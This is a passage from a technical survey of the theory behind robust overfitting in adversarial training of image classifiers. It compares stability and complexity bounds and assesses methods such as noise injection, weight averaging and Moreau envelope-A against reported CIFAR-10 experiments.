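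Free training also did better than standard training against attacks that do not use the model's gradients, so its gain in robustness is not just an artefact of gradients that mislead PGD. The best evidence that simultaneous updates do more than weaken the fit to the training data comes from Free-TRADES, which applies them to TRADES with m = 4. On CIFAR-100 with ℓ2 perturbations, robust test accuracy was 35.6% for TRADES and 40.0% for Free-TRADES, with standard deviations of at most 0.3 points over five trials. With ℓ∞ perturbations, Free-TRADES had the same robust test accuracy as TRADES on CIFAR-100 and slightly lower accuracy on CIFAR-10. Stopping TRADES earlier might have produced the same improvement in the ℓ2 comparison, because it had reached 99.6% robust accuracy on its training data.

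## Does the robust generalisation gap vanish with more data?

Some stability bounds for adversarial training shrink to zero as the training set grows, while others keep a term that no amount of data reduces. These are all upper bounds, so the remaining term does not imply that a model will always be less robust on new images than on its training images. Other arguments show that this gap vanishes under broad conditions, but it is harder to determine how much data and computation that requires.

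### The bounds as n grows

The table below compares the orders of the main bounds, with L set to 1. The exponent κ lies between 0 and 1 and varies by row. "Fixed T" means n grows while the number of steps, T, stays the same. "Fixed passes" means T grows in proportion to n, with α proportional to 1/√n in the convex rows.

| Source | Standard loss and attack | Order of the bound | Fixed T | Fixed passes |
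|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardt and colleagues | convex, no attack | αT/n | vanishes | vanishes |
| Hardt and colleagues | non-convex, no attack | T^κ/n | vanishes | vanishes |
| Xing and colleagues | convex, exact attack | α√T + αT/n | α√T remains | constant |
| Xiao and colleagues | convex, exact attack | ηαT + αT/n | ηαT remains | grows |
| Xing and colleagues | non-convex, exact attack | (T/n)^κ | vanishes | constant |
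| Xiao and colleagues | non-convex, exact attack | (1 + ηn)^(1−κ) · T^κ/n | vanishes | constant |
| Tian and Mao | any shape, attacks Lipschitz in θ | g^T/n | vanishes | grows if g > 1 |
| Farnia and Ozdaglar | non-convex in θ, strongly concave in the perturbation | T^κ/n | vanishes | vanishes |
| Cheng and colleagues | non-convex, free training, gradients of a minimum length | T^κ/n | vanishes | vanishes |

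The convex bounds of Wang and colleagues and of Hosseini and colleagues keep a term of order ηαT, like that of Xiao and colleagues.

These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Tian and Mao's bound vanishes at fixed T because it assumes a Lipschitz attack, whereas Xiao and colleagues allow the perturbed input to jump anywhere within the ball. If a convex problem and its attack satisfy both sets of assumptions, both bounds hold, and the smaller is the better guarantee. Only a lower bound on the gap itself could contradict a vanishing upper bound, but the lower bounds of Xing and colleagues and of Xiao and colleagues are on the distance between parameters, for specially constructed losses.

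The fixed-T column makes SGD look worse than it is. Two runs on datasets that differ in one example stay identical until SGD draws that example, so any bound for SGD can be replaced by one that vanishes with more data at fixed T, provided the parameters stay in a bounded region. For full-batch descent, the √T term remains in the worst case.

The non-convex bound of Xiao and colleagues also vanishes at fixed T as the number of examples n grows. In the sharper form of their 2022 theorem, the extra term is of order η^(1−κ)·(T/n)^κ. With κ = 1/2, ε = 8/255, T = 1,000 and the other constants set to 1, the bound is 0.071 for 50,000 examples and 0.0071 for five million. In 2024, however, Xiao and colleagues abbreviated the extra term to order T^κ·ε, which omits n, and concluded that robust test error rises with T even with infinitely many examples.

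Fixing the number of passes over the data is closer to practice than fixing the number of steps, since people with more data usually take more steps. With the number of passes fixed, none of the four bounds for exact attacks without strong concavity vanishes as the data grows. The convex ones could vanish with smaller step sizes, but this would slow optimisation.

### The smaller of the two convex bounds

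If the standard loss is convex, the attack is exact and α ≤ 1/β, the convex theorems of Xing and colleagues and of Xiao and colleagues both apply. Their terms without n are 2Lα√T and ηαT. Ignoring the factor 2, these are equal at

$$T = \Big(\frac{L}{\eta}\Big)^2$$

Neither paper gives this crossover, but it follows from comparing the two theorems. With L = L_z = 1 and ε = 8/255, η is 0.063 and the √T bound becomes smaller after about 250 steps. Keeping the factor 2 raises this to about 1,000 steps, or less than three passes over CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. At ε = 2/255, both step counts are 16 times as large. For an ℓ∞ attack, L_z can be as large as 55, in which case the √T bound is smaller from the first step.

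For almost any realistic training run, the linear bound is therefore the weaker guarantee (257 against 40 for the main CIFAR-10 run of Rice and colleagues), although it has the advantage of vanishing at ε = 0. Applying the inequality of Xiao and colleagues to the squared distance between the runs replaces ηαT with √2·ηα√T, which also vanishes at ε = 0 and is smaller than 2Lα√T whenever η < √2·L. This term does not contain n either, so more data alone does not remove it.

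### Why the leftover term depends on the optimiser

Exact minimisation avoids the leftover term. If the adversarial objective is strongly convex with constant λ, its minimisers on neighbouring datasets are at most 2L/(λn) apart, however abruptly its gradient jumps. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that minimisers of strongly convex objectives are stable no matter which method finds them.

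For SGD on the same objective, Xiao and colleagues bound the distance between two runs by η/λ + 2L/(λn). The first term, which does not depend on n, T or α, gives the term Lη/λ in their bound on the gap.

Tracking the squared distance gives a much smaller limit. On a shared example, strong convexity multiplies the squared distance by at most (1 − αλ)², and the jump then adds at most 2α²η². These balance at no more than 2αη²/λ, so

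$$\delta \le \eta\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha}{\lambda}} + \frac{2L}{\lambda n}$$

With L = 1, λ = α = 0.01, η = 0.063 and n = 50,000, the leftover term falls from 6.3 to 0.089. Reducing α to 0.0001 lowers it to 0.0089, close to the 0.004 by which exact minimisers can differ. As α goes to zero, only the bound for exact minimisers remains.

A smaller step size α makes training slower. Apart from the noise in SGD, the distance from a minimiser shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every 1/(αλ) steps. For α = 0.0001 that is a million steps, or 20 passes over 50,000 examples. The leftover term measures how much SGD with a given step size keeps moving around the minimum. A different algorithm on the same objective does not have this term, so it is not a property of the robust learning problem.

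### Small steps and the price of n² of them

Without strong convexity, SGD can also reach a small gap by taking many tiny steps. Xing and colleagues consider T = n² and α = n^(−3/2). Three quantities then have the same order:

$$\alpha\sqrt T = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \frac{\alpha T}{n} = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}, \qquad \frac{1}{\alpha T} = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

The first two terms bound the generalisation gap, and the third is the main part of the optimisation error. The excess risk is therefore of order 1/√n, which is the best possible order for convex losses in general.

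Bassily and colleagues show that no other choice of step sizes gets this rate from their bound in substantially fewer steps. With a constant step size α, a small optimisation error requires αT to be at least of order √n, and a small gap requires α√T to be at most of order 1/√n. Dividing the first condition by the second shows that √T must be at least of order n, so T must be at least of order n².

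For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training examples, n² steps is 2.5 billion. With one example per step, this means 50,000 passes over the data, 250 times as many as in the main run of Rice and colleagues. Larger batches require more passes, because the √T term depends on the number of steps. The same schedule would require 6.4 million passes with batches of 128, and 2.5 billion with full-batch descent. Each step also includes an attack. Xing and colleagues call the schedule impractical.

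A weaker guarantee is much cheaper. Suppose L = 1 and SGD starts at distance 1 from the optimum, uses one example per step and averages its iterates. Choosing α = T^(−3/4)/2 balances the √T term against the optimisation error. The bounds of Bassily and colleagues then give:

| Passes over 50,000 examples | α | Bound on the gap | Bound on the optimisation error | Bound on the excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
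| 1 | 0.00015 | 0.068 | 0.067 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 0.0000028 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.038 |
| 50,000 | 0.000000045 | 0.013 | 0.0045 | 0.018 |

Increasing the number of passes from 200 to 50,000 only halves the last column. With the number of passes fixed, this choice of α also makes the excess risk shrink as n grows, though at the slower rate of n^(−1/4).

The √T bound shows that the gap vanishes with more data, but the linear bound of Xiao and colleagues does not. On the schedule with n² steps, αT equals √n, so the extra term in the linear bound is η√n, which is 14 for CIFAR-10 and grows with n.

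An inexact attack can undermine the guarantee. For an attack error of Δ, Xing and colleagues add a term of order L_zΔαT to the bound, which becomes L_zΔ√n on the same schedule. With L_z = 1, Δ = 8/255 and n = 50,000 images, this term is about 7. To keep it of order 1/√n, Δ would have to shrink like 1/n, to around 1/200 of one colour level for the same number of images. This is also only an upper bound, so it does not prove that PGD fails on the schedule, but the proof no longer covers PGD.

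#### A small excess risk does not require a small gap

Achieving low robust test loss alone does not require n² steps. For a convex loss, the classical single-pass guarantee of DL/√n, where D is the distance from the starting point to the optimum, also applies to exact adversarial training. With D = L = 1, the guarantee is 0.0045, which is better than any row of the table.

That analysis bounds the test loss directly and does not guarantee that the gap is small. *Benign Underfitting of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) shows that the gap can stay large. For some convex problems, one pass of SGD reaches a population risk within order 1/√n of the best possible, while the size of its generalisation gap is at least of order α√n. This lower bound has the same form as the √T term in the stability bound with T = n. At the usual step size α of order 1/√n, the lower bound is constant, so the gap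 does not vanish as the dataset grows.

The instability can therefore be real without harming test performance. In those problems the model fits its training data much less well than it could, and the paper calls this underfitting benign. In robust overfitting, by contrast, the network keeps improving on its training data while its test robustness falls. At least for convex losses, the instability adds computation rather than a need for more data, since the data suffice for the best general rate and SGD needs the extra steps only if the gap must also be small.

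### The gap for a network of fixed size

There is also a way to bound the gap without following the optimiser. Suppose the adversarial loss lies between 0 and 1 and is L-Lipschitz in θ, and that the p parameters stay within distance r of the origin. A finite grid of about (3r/ζ)^p parameter vectors comes within ζ of every possible model. For one fixed model, the training loss is close to the population loss with high probability. Applying this to every grid point at once, and ignoring a small term for the probability of failure, gives

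$$R_D(\theta)-R_S(\theta) \le 2L\zeta + \sqrt{\frac{p\log(3r/\zeta)}{2n}}$$

for all models simultaneously. With p fixed, the right-hand side can be made as small as desired by first choosing a small ζ and then a large n. This argument needs neither convexity nor smoothness and holds for any number of steps. Under its assumptions, the robust generalisation gap does vanish with enough data, even if the training algorithm is unstable. The terms without n in the stability bounds cannot be the actual gap in this limit.

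For a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 in this way requires about ten billion images when Lr = 1. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and at that size the bound is too large to limit the gap for a loss between 0 and 1.

Bounds of this type hold for every model in a class at once and are called uniform convergence bounds. Bassily and colleagues note that without further structure, uniform convergence for convex losses cannot be faster than order √(p/n), where p is the number of parameters and n is the number of training examples. Their stability bounds do not contain p, so they are useful when p is larger than n.

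Stability also distinguishes between training procedures. The early-stopped and final networks in Rice and colleagues' experiments have the same architecture and training data, so the grid argument gives the same bound for both unless their parameters lie in regions of different size. A stability bound can change with T, α and the attack, which Xiao and colleagues (2024) present as an advantage of stability.

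### How an attack changes the complexity of a class

Rademacher complexity refines the grid argument. It measures how well the losses in a class can match random signs on the training examples:

$$\mathfrak R_n = \mathbb E\,\sup_{\theta}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,h(\theta;z_i)$$

where each sign sᵢ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. With high probability, the gap of every model is at most 2𝔑ₙ plus a term of order 1/√n, writing 𝔑ₙ for this complexity.

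In *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) proved that, for linear classifiers, the adversarial Rademacher complexity is never smaller than the ordinary one and can depend more strongly on the input dimension d. An ℓ∞ attack of size ε lowers the margin yθᵀx by ε‖θ‖₁. If the Euclidean norm of θ is at most W, then ‖θ‖₁ can be as large as W√d, which adds a term of order εW√(d/n) to the complexity for n training examples. Limiting ‖θ‖₁ instead removes the factor √d from this term.

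The added term is small for typical images. If the colour values are around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the ordinary complexity of the linear class is around 0.5·W√(d/n), and an attack with ε = 8/255 increases it by about 0.03·W√(d/n), or 6%. Both terms vanish as n grows, whatever T is, so the attack cannot cause a permanent gap for linear classifiers of bounded norm.

*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a much larger class, an attack of any radius at most doubles the Rademacher complexity. The class contains all predictors that take values between −1 and 1 and are M-Lipschitz in the input, and the result holds for the squared loss and Euclidean perturbations. The worst perturbation moves the prediction to either its highest or its lowest value in the perturbation ball. As functions of the original input, these two extremes are also bounded M-Lipschitz predictors.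 The adversarial loss is the larger of their two ordinary losses, and the complexity of a maximum is at most the sum of the complexities.

This doesn't conflict with the extra √d factor for linear classifiers. The highest value of a linear function over a ball includes a term in the norm of θ, so it falls outside the original linear class. The Lipschitz class already contains the functions that give the highest and lowest values over a ball, but it is so large that its complexity shrinks only like n^(−1/d). For d = 3,072, halving the complexity would take 2^3072 times as much data.

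More and colleagues also give a lower bound on the gap itself. Let v be the variance of the noise in the labels and R₀ the squared loss on the unperturbed training examples. Then the robust gap is at least

$$v-\big(\sqrt{R_0}+M\varepsilon\big)^2$$

provided that √R₀ + Mε is below √v. For v = 0.25, R₀ = 0 and Mε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.24. The formula does not contain n, but a model cannot keep fitting noisy labels forever with the same M. The Lipschitz constant it needs grows at least like n^(1/d), so for fixed M the gap must eventually close. In high dimension this growth is so slow that it offers little help at realistic dataset sizes.

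*The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) gives a related result in which network size matters. It defines "class stability" as the expected distance from an input to the decision boundary. Class stability concerns changes to a trained classifier's input, whereas algorithmic stability concerns changes to the training set. The theorem assumes that Lipschitz functions of the inputs concentrate closely around their means, and that even the best classifier in the class makes some errors.

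Suppose a classifier's training error is clearly below that unavoidable error rate, and its class has p parameters, with p at least n. Its class stability, which is its average distance to the decision boundary, is then at most of order √(p/(nd)), apart from a term that is small in high dimension. A classifier therefore needs around nd parameters to fit the data this closely and keep a large average distance to the boundary. For CIFAR-10, that is 154 million if d is the number of colour values per image, though von Berg and colleagues suggest that the data's intrinsic dimension, which may be lower, could replace d.

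Within the theorem's range, adding data makes it harder for a network of fixed size to overfit while staying robust. The theorem concerns ordinary classification error, so it does not bound the robust generalisation gap. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, class stability rose with network width and tracked test accuracy. These results are consistent with the theory, but the experiments did not test the stability of the training algorithm.

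### Whether minimising robust training error is enough

A vanishing gap for every model is sufficient for learning, but not always necessary. The VC dimension of a class of classifiers is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. In ordinary classification, finite VC dimension guarantees that minimising training error works with enough data. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that minimising robust training error can fail even when the VC dimension is finite.

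Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved that every class with finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, for any set of allowed perturbations. But the learner may have to be improper, able to return a classifier from outside the class, such as a majority vote of several members, because for some classes every proper learner fails even with unlimited data. Xiao and colleagues point out that the positive result uses sample compression, which reconstructs a classifier from a small part of the training set, because uniform convergence does not hold in this setting.

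Adversarial training is proper because it always returns a network of the chosen architecture. Montasser and colleagues' theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee for it based on VC dimension alone, but does not show that it fails for neural networks. The grid argument avoids the counterexamples by requiring a loss that is Lipschitz in a fixed number of bounded parameters, and the convex results also assume more than finite VC dimension.

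### When robustness needs more examples

Even if the gap vanishes, robust learning may need far more data than ordinary learning. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that this can happen. A simple version of their Gaussian model shows why.

Each label y is 1 or −1. The input is yθ* plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation d^(1/4) in every coordinate, where each coordinate of θ* is 1 or −1. The learner averages yᵢxᵢ over its n examples and uses the result w as the weights of a linear classifier. For d = 10,000 the noise has standard deviation 10, and an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.5 can cancel half of the signal in every coordinate. Calculating the expected accuracies gives approximately:

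| Training examples | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 0.1% |
| 25 | over 99.9% | 68% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The errors in the weights largely cancel when the classifier adds up 10,000 coordinates of an unperturbed input, but not under attack, because the attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁ and errors of either sign increase ‖w‖₁. Averaging n examples reduces the error in each weight to d^(1/4)/√n. For robustness, ε times this error must be small compared with the signal of size 1, so n must be of order ε²√d.

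Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can avoid this growth, up to a logarithmic factor, while a single example can be enough for good ordinary accuracy. The extra data here supply information about θ* that a more stable optimiser or more computation cannot.

Stability bounds cannot establish such a separation, because they only give upper limits on the error of particular algorithms. An example is the convex guarantee DL/√n in the Gaussian model. A good linear classifier there has norm D of order 1/√d, and L is of order d^(3/4) because of the noise in the inputs. The attack adds only ε√d to L, which is of lower order. The guarantee therefore requires about √d examples with or without an attack, even though ordinary learning can succeed with one.

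## Do training methods designed for stability reduce robust overfitting?

If instability causes part of robust overfitting, a more stable training algorithm should reduce it without more data, though no algorithm can make up for having fewer examples than the problem requires. Researchers have used stability theory to propose noise injection and an algorithm called Moreau envelope-A, and to justify weight averaging and cyclic learning rates.

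A training method designed for stability reduces robust overfitting if it stops robust test accuracy from falling late in training. To be more useful than early stopping, it also has to finish with higher robust test accuracy than the peak that plain adversarial training reaches. A smaller robust generalisation gap is not enough evidence that the method works, because a method can narrow the gap just by fitting the training data less well. This poorer fit explained most of the effect of free adversarial training.

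### Noise that moves training away from gradient jumps

Each step of the noise-injection algorithm of Xing and colleagues works as follows:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise to every parameter and to every coordinate of the input.
2. Run the attack on the noisy input, against the noisy parameters.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the noisy parameters and the attacked input.
4. Use this gradient to update the original parameters, without the noise, and project them back into the allowed region.

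The noise changes where the algorithm computes the gradient. In the one-parameter regression example (x = y = 1, ε = 0.5), runs at 0.99 and 1.01 move apart because they lie on either side of the gradient's jump at θ = 1. If both runs add the same noise to θ, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the jump lies between their noisy parameters only when the noise is between −0.01 and 0.01, which happens 8% of the time. Otherwise both runs compute their gradients on the same side of the jump, and the distance between them shrinks slightly.

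The proof extends this idea to several parameters. Call a step bad if it computes the gradient within a small distance ζ of a jump, and let P be the probability of a bad step. After any other step, parameters on the far side of a jump are more than ζ away. The gradient therefore changes by at most B/ζ times the distance moved, for some constant B, and the loss behaves like a smooth one with β = B/ζ. If α ≤ ζ/B, the expected distance between two runs is at most of order

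$$\Big(\sqrt P+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\alpha\sqrt T+\Big(P+\frac1n+\Delta\Big)\alpha T$$

where Δ is the error of the attack. Without noise, the bound has a full α√T in place of the first term. With P = 0.01 and n = 50,000, noise reduces that term by a factor of about 10.

However, the noise also adds a term, PαT, to the bound. If P stays at 0.01 and the attack is exact, then, ignoring constants, the bound with noise exceeds the bound without it after about 8,000 steps, or about 20 passes over CIFAR-10 in batches of 128. A smaller ζ lowers P but also requires a smaller α. More noise also lowers P, but the bound on the optimisation error grows in proportion to the size of the noise.

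Xing and colleagues prove this for linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge loss, with Gaussian inputs. The result holds for most training sets but not for every pair of neighbouring training sets, so it does not establish uniform stability. They also prove a version for a two-layer network that trains only its hidden layer and stays close to a linear model. For ℓ∞ attacks, where jumps are more common, noise still helps but the bounds are worse.

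In their simulated regression, noise mainly removed the largest changes in the gradient. With noise of standard deviation 0.02, the average ratio of gradient change to parameter change fell only from 179 to 168, but its 99.9th percentile fell from 323 to 234. Both runs used batches of 100, so batch sampling noise does not explain the difference. The comparison is imprecise, however, because a 99.9th percentile depends on only a few steps.

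### Noise injection on CIFAR-10

The experiment with deep networks used different kinds of noise from those in the theorem. The noise in each layer's weights started at a tenth of the weights' standard deviation, and training adjusted this fraction. For noise in the inputs, Xing and colleagues used data augmentation, which randomly shifts and mirrors the images. They trained a narrow Wide ResNet for 100 epochs and repeated each setting five times. The table gives average robust accuracies and gaps in percentage points, with ε = 0.5 for ℓ2 attacks and 8/255 for ℓ∞ attacks.

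| Method | Augmentation | Weight noise | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | no | no | 97.2 | 55.5 | 41.7 |
| | yes | no | 72.5 | 52.7 | 19.8 |
| | yes | yes | 69.3 | 54.7 | 14.6 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | no | no | 75.5 | 37.1 | 38.5 |
| | yes | no | 50.5 | 36.2 | 14.3 |
| | yes | yes | 47.9 | 37.6 | 10.3 |
| TRADES, ℓ2 | no | no | 91.4 | 51.6 | 39.9 |
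| | yes | no | 67.6 | 57.0 | 10.6 |
| | yes | yes | 65.9 | 61.5 | 4.4 |

For plain adversarial training, the gap between training and test accuracy narrows almost entirely because training accuracy falls. Under ℓ∞ attacks, combining augmentation and noise lowers training accuracy by 27.6 points and raises test accuracy by 0.6 points. Under ℓ2 attacks, the combination slightly lowers test accuracy.

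Most of this comes from augmentation, which is already standard practice in adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Augmentation is a poor test of the theory about gradient jumps, because moving a whole image by several pixels changes it far more than avoiding a jump would require, and because augmentation also gives the network more varied images to learn from.

Weight noise gave more encouraging results. Adding it to augmentation raised test accuracy by 2.0 points for ℓ2 training, 1.5 for ℓ∞ training and 4.5 for TRADES. This gain accounts for almost three quarters of the further reduction in the gap for TRADES and a little over a third for plain adversarial training. Xing and colleagues report the spread of the gap across repetitions but not of test accuracy, and they regard the change for plain adversarial training as insignificant. The clearest evidence that their method improves robustness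 on new images is the TRADES result, where augmentation and noise together raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 61.5%.

Xing and colleagues say that noise injection aims to narrow the generalisation gap without sacrificing test performance, not to raise test accuracy. They consider the high training accuracy of plain adversarial training deceptive. But under their theory, small noise raises the training loss at most slightly, so if it closes the gap, the test loss must fall. A large drop in training accuracy therefore suggests that something other than avoiding jumps is narrowing the gap.

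The table does not show whether noise prevents robust overfitting, because it gives one accuracy per setting instead of comparing the best and last checkpoints. It also includes no ordinary training with the same noise. According to Xing and colleagues, noise should matter more in adversarial training, so if weight noise helped ordinary training equally, it would probably be acting as a general regulariser.

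### Averaging the weights

Stochastic weight averaging uses the average of the parameters from many points in training instead of the final ones. In 2022, Xiao and colleagues proved that this halves their stability bound for convex losses. Their analysis allows the distance between two runs to grow by α(η + 2L/n) at every step. The distance between the averages is at most the average of the distances along the way, and for steady growth this is about half the final distance. With a constant step size, this gives

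$$\rho \le L\Big(\frac{\eta}{2}+\frac{L}{n}\Big)\alpha T$$

Their bound on the optimisation error stays the same. In the earlier stopping-time example, averaging therefore lowers the best bound on the excess risk from 0.51 to 0.36.

The theorem also states this halving for varying step sizes, but the proof supports it only for constant step sizes and some special schedules. An early step affects nearly every set of parameters in the average, while a late step affects only a few. Under the step-wise schedule of Rice and colleagues, the early steps are the largest, so averaging over the whole run lowers the bound by about 27%. If the distance grows like √T, as in the tighter convex analysis, averaging with a constant step size lowers the bound by a third.

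Halving an upper bound on the generalisation gap doesn't necessarily halve the gap itself, because the original bound may be looser than the new one. Averaging models over training can also make the algorithm less stable. If two runs separate early and later reach the same minimum, their final models are identical but their averages still differ.

Averaging can also help. In the earlier pair of runs on |θ|, the final models are 0.02 or 0.18 apart, depending on when training stops, while their averages are 0.08 apart. Averaging removes much of the back-and-forth movement that gradient jumps cause, but it brings the models closer together only if training stops when they are 0.18 apart.

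The theorem also does not explain why averaging would be especially useful for adversarial training. Averaging halves both the term from gradient jumps and the ordinary 1/n term, so the bound for adversarial training exceeds that for ordinary training by the same factor as it does without averaging. Xiao and colleagues did not test weight averaging in their 2022 experiments, but their 2024 paper includes it as a special case of Moreau envelope-A.

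### Cyclic learning rates

A cyclic schedule raises the step size linearly from zero to a peak and then lowers it linearly back to zero. If the peak is 2α, the step sizes add up to αT over T steps, the same as with a constant step size of α. The bound of Xiao and colleagues depends only on this sum, so the schedule does not improve the bound for a fixed number of steps.

Xiao and colleagues argue that cyclic schedules improve stability indirectly, as another form of early stopping, because they usually need fewer steps to fit the training data and fewer steps give a smaller bound. The tighter convex bound depends on the sum of the squared step sizes, which is a third larger for the cyclic schedule. This makes the bound's main term about 15% larger for the same T, so the schedule has to save at least a quarter of the steps to compensate.

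Their experiments did not test whether shorter training helps. They raised the learning rate for 80 epochs and lowered it for 120, so training lasted 200 epochs, as it did with their step-wise schedule. They attribute this schedule's effect mainly to optimisation. In experiments by Rice and colleagues, smoother schedules did not prevent robust overfitting.

### Moreau envelope-A

Weight averaging and cyclic schedules leave a term in the bound that more data does not remove. In 2024, Xiao and colleagues designed Moreau envelope-A to eliminate it. The letter A stands for any ordinary training algorithm, such as SGD. Their method adds a second set of parameters u, an anchor, and penalises the model for moving away from it:

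$$M(u)=\min_\theta\Big[R_S(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-u\|^2\Big]$$

The function M is the Moreau envelope of the training risk R_S. Minimising M over u gives the same solutions as minimising R_S. The penalty is never negative, so M cannot fall below the minimum of R_S, and it reaches that minimum when u minimises R_S.

This divides training into two problems, each with a property that helps stability. If the adversarial loss is convex, the inner problem over θ for a fixed anchor u is strongly convex with constant λ and has an exact solution θ(u). By Bousquet and Elisseeff's argument, the solutions for two neighbouring datasets are at most 2L/(λn) apart.

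The outer problem over u is smooth. Its gradient, which Xiao and colleagues take from classical work on convex functions, is

$$\nabla M(u)=\lambda\,(u-\theta(u))$$

The dependence of θ(u) on u adds nothing to this gradient because θ(u) minimises the inner objective. Convexity also implies that u − θ(u) never changes by more than u does. The gradient of M is therefore λ-Lipschitz.

For R_S = |θ| and λ = 1, the envelope is u²/2 when u is between −1 and 1, and |u| − 1/2 elsewhere, so it has no kink at zero. Anchors at 0.01 and −0.01 both have the inner solution θ = 0, so an outer step with α = 0.1 moves them closer together, to 0.009 and −0.009. Plain gradient descent on |θ| with the same step size moves them further apart.

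The algorithm alternates between the two problems:

1. Run algorithm A for N steps on the inner problem, starting from the current θ.
2. Move the anchor towards the result: u ← (1 − αλ)u + αλθ.

When α ≤ 1/λ, the outer step cannot increase the distance between two anchors trained on the same data. Replacing one example moves the inner solution by at most 2L/(λn), and the outer step multiplies this by αλ, so each step adds at most 2αL/n to the distance. If A returns a point within distance e of the exact inner solution, the resulting bound is

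$$\rho\le L\Big(\frac{2L}{n}+2\lambda e\Big)\sum_{t=1}^T\alpha_t$$

When the inner problem is solved exactly, this matches Hardt and colleagues' bound for smooth convex losses, where T is the number of outer steps. The radius ε affects the bound only through L.

The method also covers some non-convex losses. If the standard loss is β-smooth in θ, adding (β/2)‖θ‖² makes it convex. Adding the same term also makes the adversarial loss convex, because a maximum of convex functions is convex. An inner penalty with λ > β therefore makes the inner problem strongly convex. Xiao and colleagues state a bound of order T^κ/n for shrinking outer steps and accurate inner solutions.

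Their proof of this exponent wrongly assumes that, as in Hardt and colleagues' analysis, two runs stay identical until SGD first draws the differing example. The exact inner solution depends on the whole dataset, so the runs can differ from the first outer step. Without that assumption, the same recursion gives a bound of order T^(2βc)/n for λ = 2β and outer step sizes of at most c/t. This bound grows faster with T but still vanishes as n grows, so the main claim holds.

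### How it differs from smoothing, proximal methods and weight decay

Ordinary Moreau–Yosida smoothing gives each of the n training examples its own envelope and then averages the envelopes, so it must solve a separate inner problem for every example. Xiao and colleagues note that for deep learning this would mean storing n networks, or one for each batch. They also cite a stability guarantee for this method that requires about n^4.5 steps. Moreau envelope-A avoids the separate inner problems by applying a single envelope to the average loss.

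The proximal point method replaces the anchor with the inner solution at every step, which corresponds to α = 1/λ. The analysis shows that the method is stable for convex losses. The non-convex theorem does not cover it because that theorem requires the outer steps to shrink.

Weight decay corresponds to an anchor fixed at zero. It also makes a convex objective strongly convex but changes the solution, so λ has to stay small. In the non-convex case, strong convexity requires λ > β, which could pull the parameters too strongly towards zero. A moving anchor allows a large λ without changing the solutions.

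Weight averaging is the special case of Moreau envelope-A with λ = 0 and αλ replaced by a fixed or shrinking weight. The inner steps are then plain SGD, and u is an average of the parameters that SGD visits. In the main experiments, Xiao and colleagues set αλ = 1/t on outer step t, which makes u the ordinary average of all inner results so far. Moreau envelope-A is therefore weight averaging plus a force that pulls the model towards the average during training.

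### The cost of accurate inner solutions

Xiao and colleagues say that their method adds no computational overhead. In practice, they suggest updating the anchor once per epoch, which requires the same number of attacks and gradient calculations as SGD. The method does have to store a second copy of the parameters.

The theorem requires much more computation than this. To keep the term 2λe as small as 2L/n, the inner solution must be accurate to about 1/(λn). SGD on a non-smooth, strongly convex problem has an error of order 1/(λ√N) after N steps, so N must be of order n², as in the impractical schedule of tiny SGD steps. The claim of no overhead therefore means that the method needs no more computation than other methods with comparable guarantees.

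With N = 50,000, which is one pass over the data with one example per step, the inner error can be about 224 times too large. For a convex loss with L = λ = 1 and 200 outer steps, this raises the stability bound from about 0.0002 to 0.05. The bound is still useful, but it relies on convexity and on constants that are unknown for real networks.

### Moreau envelope-A in experiments

Xiao and colleagues trained networks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ℓ∞ attacks of radius 8/255. With SGD, robust test accuracy started to fall around epoch 100. With Moreau envelope-A, it did not fall on any of the three datasets, so the method prevented robust overfitting in these runs.

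They also measured test accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that is harder to withstand than PGD alone. The table gives results for a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, with and without extra machine-labelled images. ME-SGD is Moreau envelope-A with SGD as the inner algorithm.

| Training method | Adversarial loss (%) | TRADES loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 50.80 | 51.91 |
| ME-SGD | 51.66 | 55.23 |
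| SGD, extra data | 58.41 | 59.45 |
| ME-SGD, extra data | 59.14 | 62.76 |

These are gains in test accuracy, so a weaker fit to the training data cannot explain them. For the adversarial loss they are small, at 0.9 points without extra data and 0.7 with it. For TRADES they are about 3.3 points in both cases. In Rice and colleagues' main run, robust overfitting lowered test accuracy by about 8 points. A gain of 0.9 suggests either that the SGD baseline already used early stopping or that the new method recovers only a small part of that drop. The baseline numbers come from an earlier paper by another group, so differences in training setup could also affect the comparison.

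Extra data added about 7.5 points whether or not training used Moreau envelope-A. Xiao and colleagues take this as support for treating robust overfitting and a shortage of data as separate sources of error. The pattern fits that view but does not identify the mechanism, because any two largely independent improvements, such as weight averaging and extra data, would produce it.

In their toy experiment, they minimised the sum of absolute differences between ten parameters and samples from a Gaussian distribution, with up to 100,000 samples, and report that the generalisation gap of SGD did not converge to zero. With ten bounded parameters, however, the gap must converge to zero for any algorithm, by the same kind of argument as for networks of fixed size. At 100,000 samples, the sampling error for a fixed model is only about 0.006. A larger persistent difference would have to come from something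 other than generalisation, such as SGD continuing to move around the minimum.

### Is averaging enough?

The most informative experiment varies λ while training with the TRADES loss on CIFAR-10. The table compares some of the resulting robust accuracies with the convex stability bound for L = 1, n = 50,000, exact inner solutions and 200 outer steps with αλ = 1/t.

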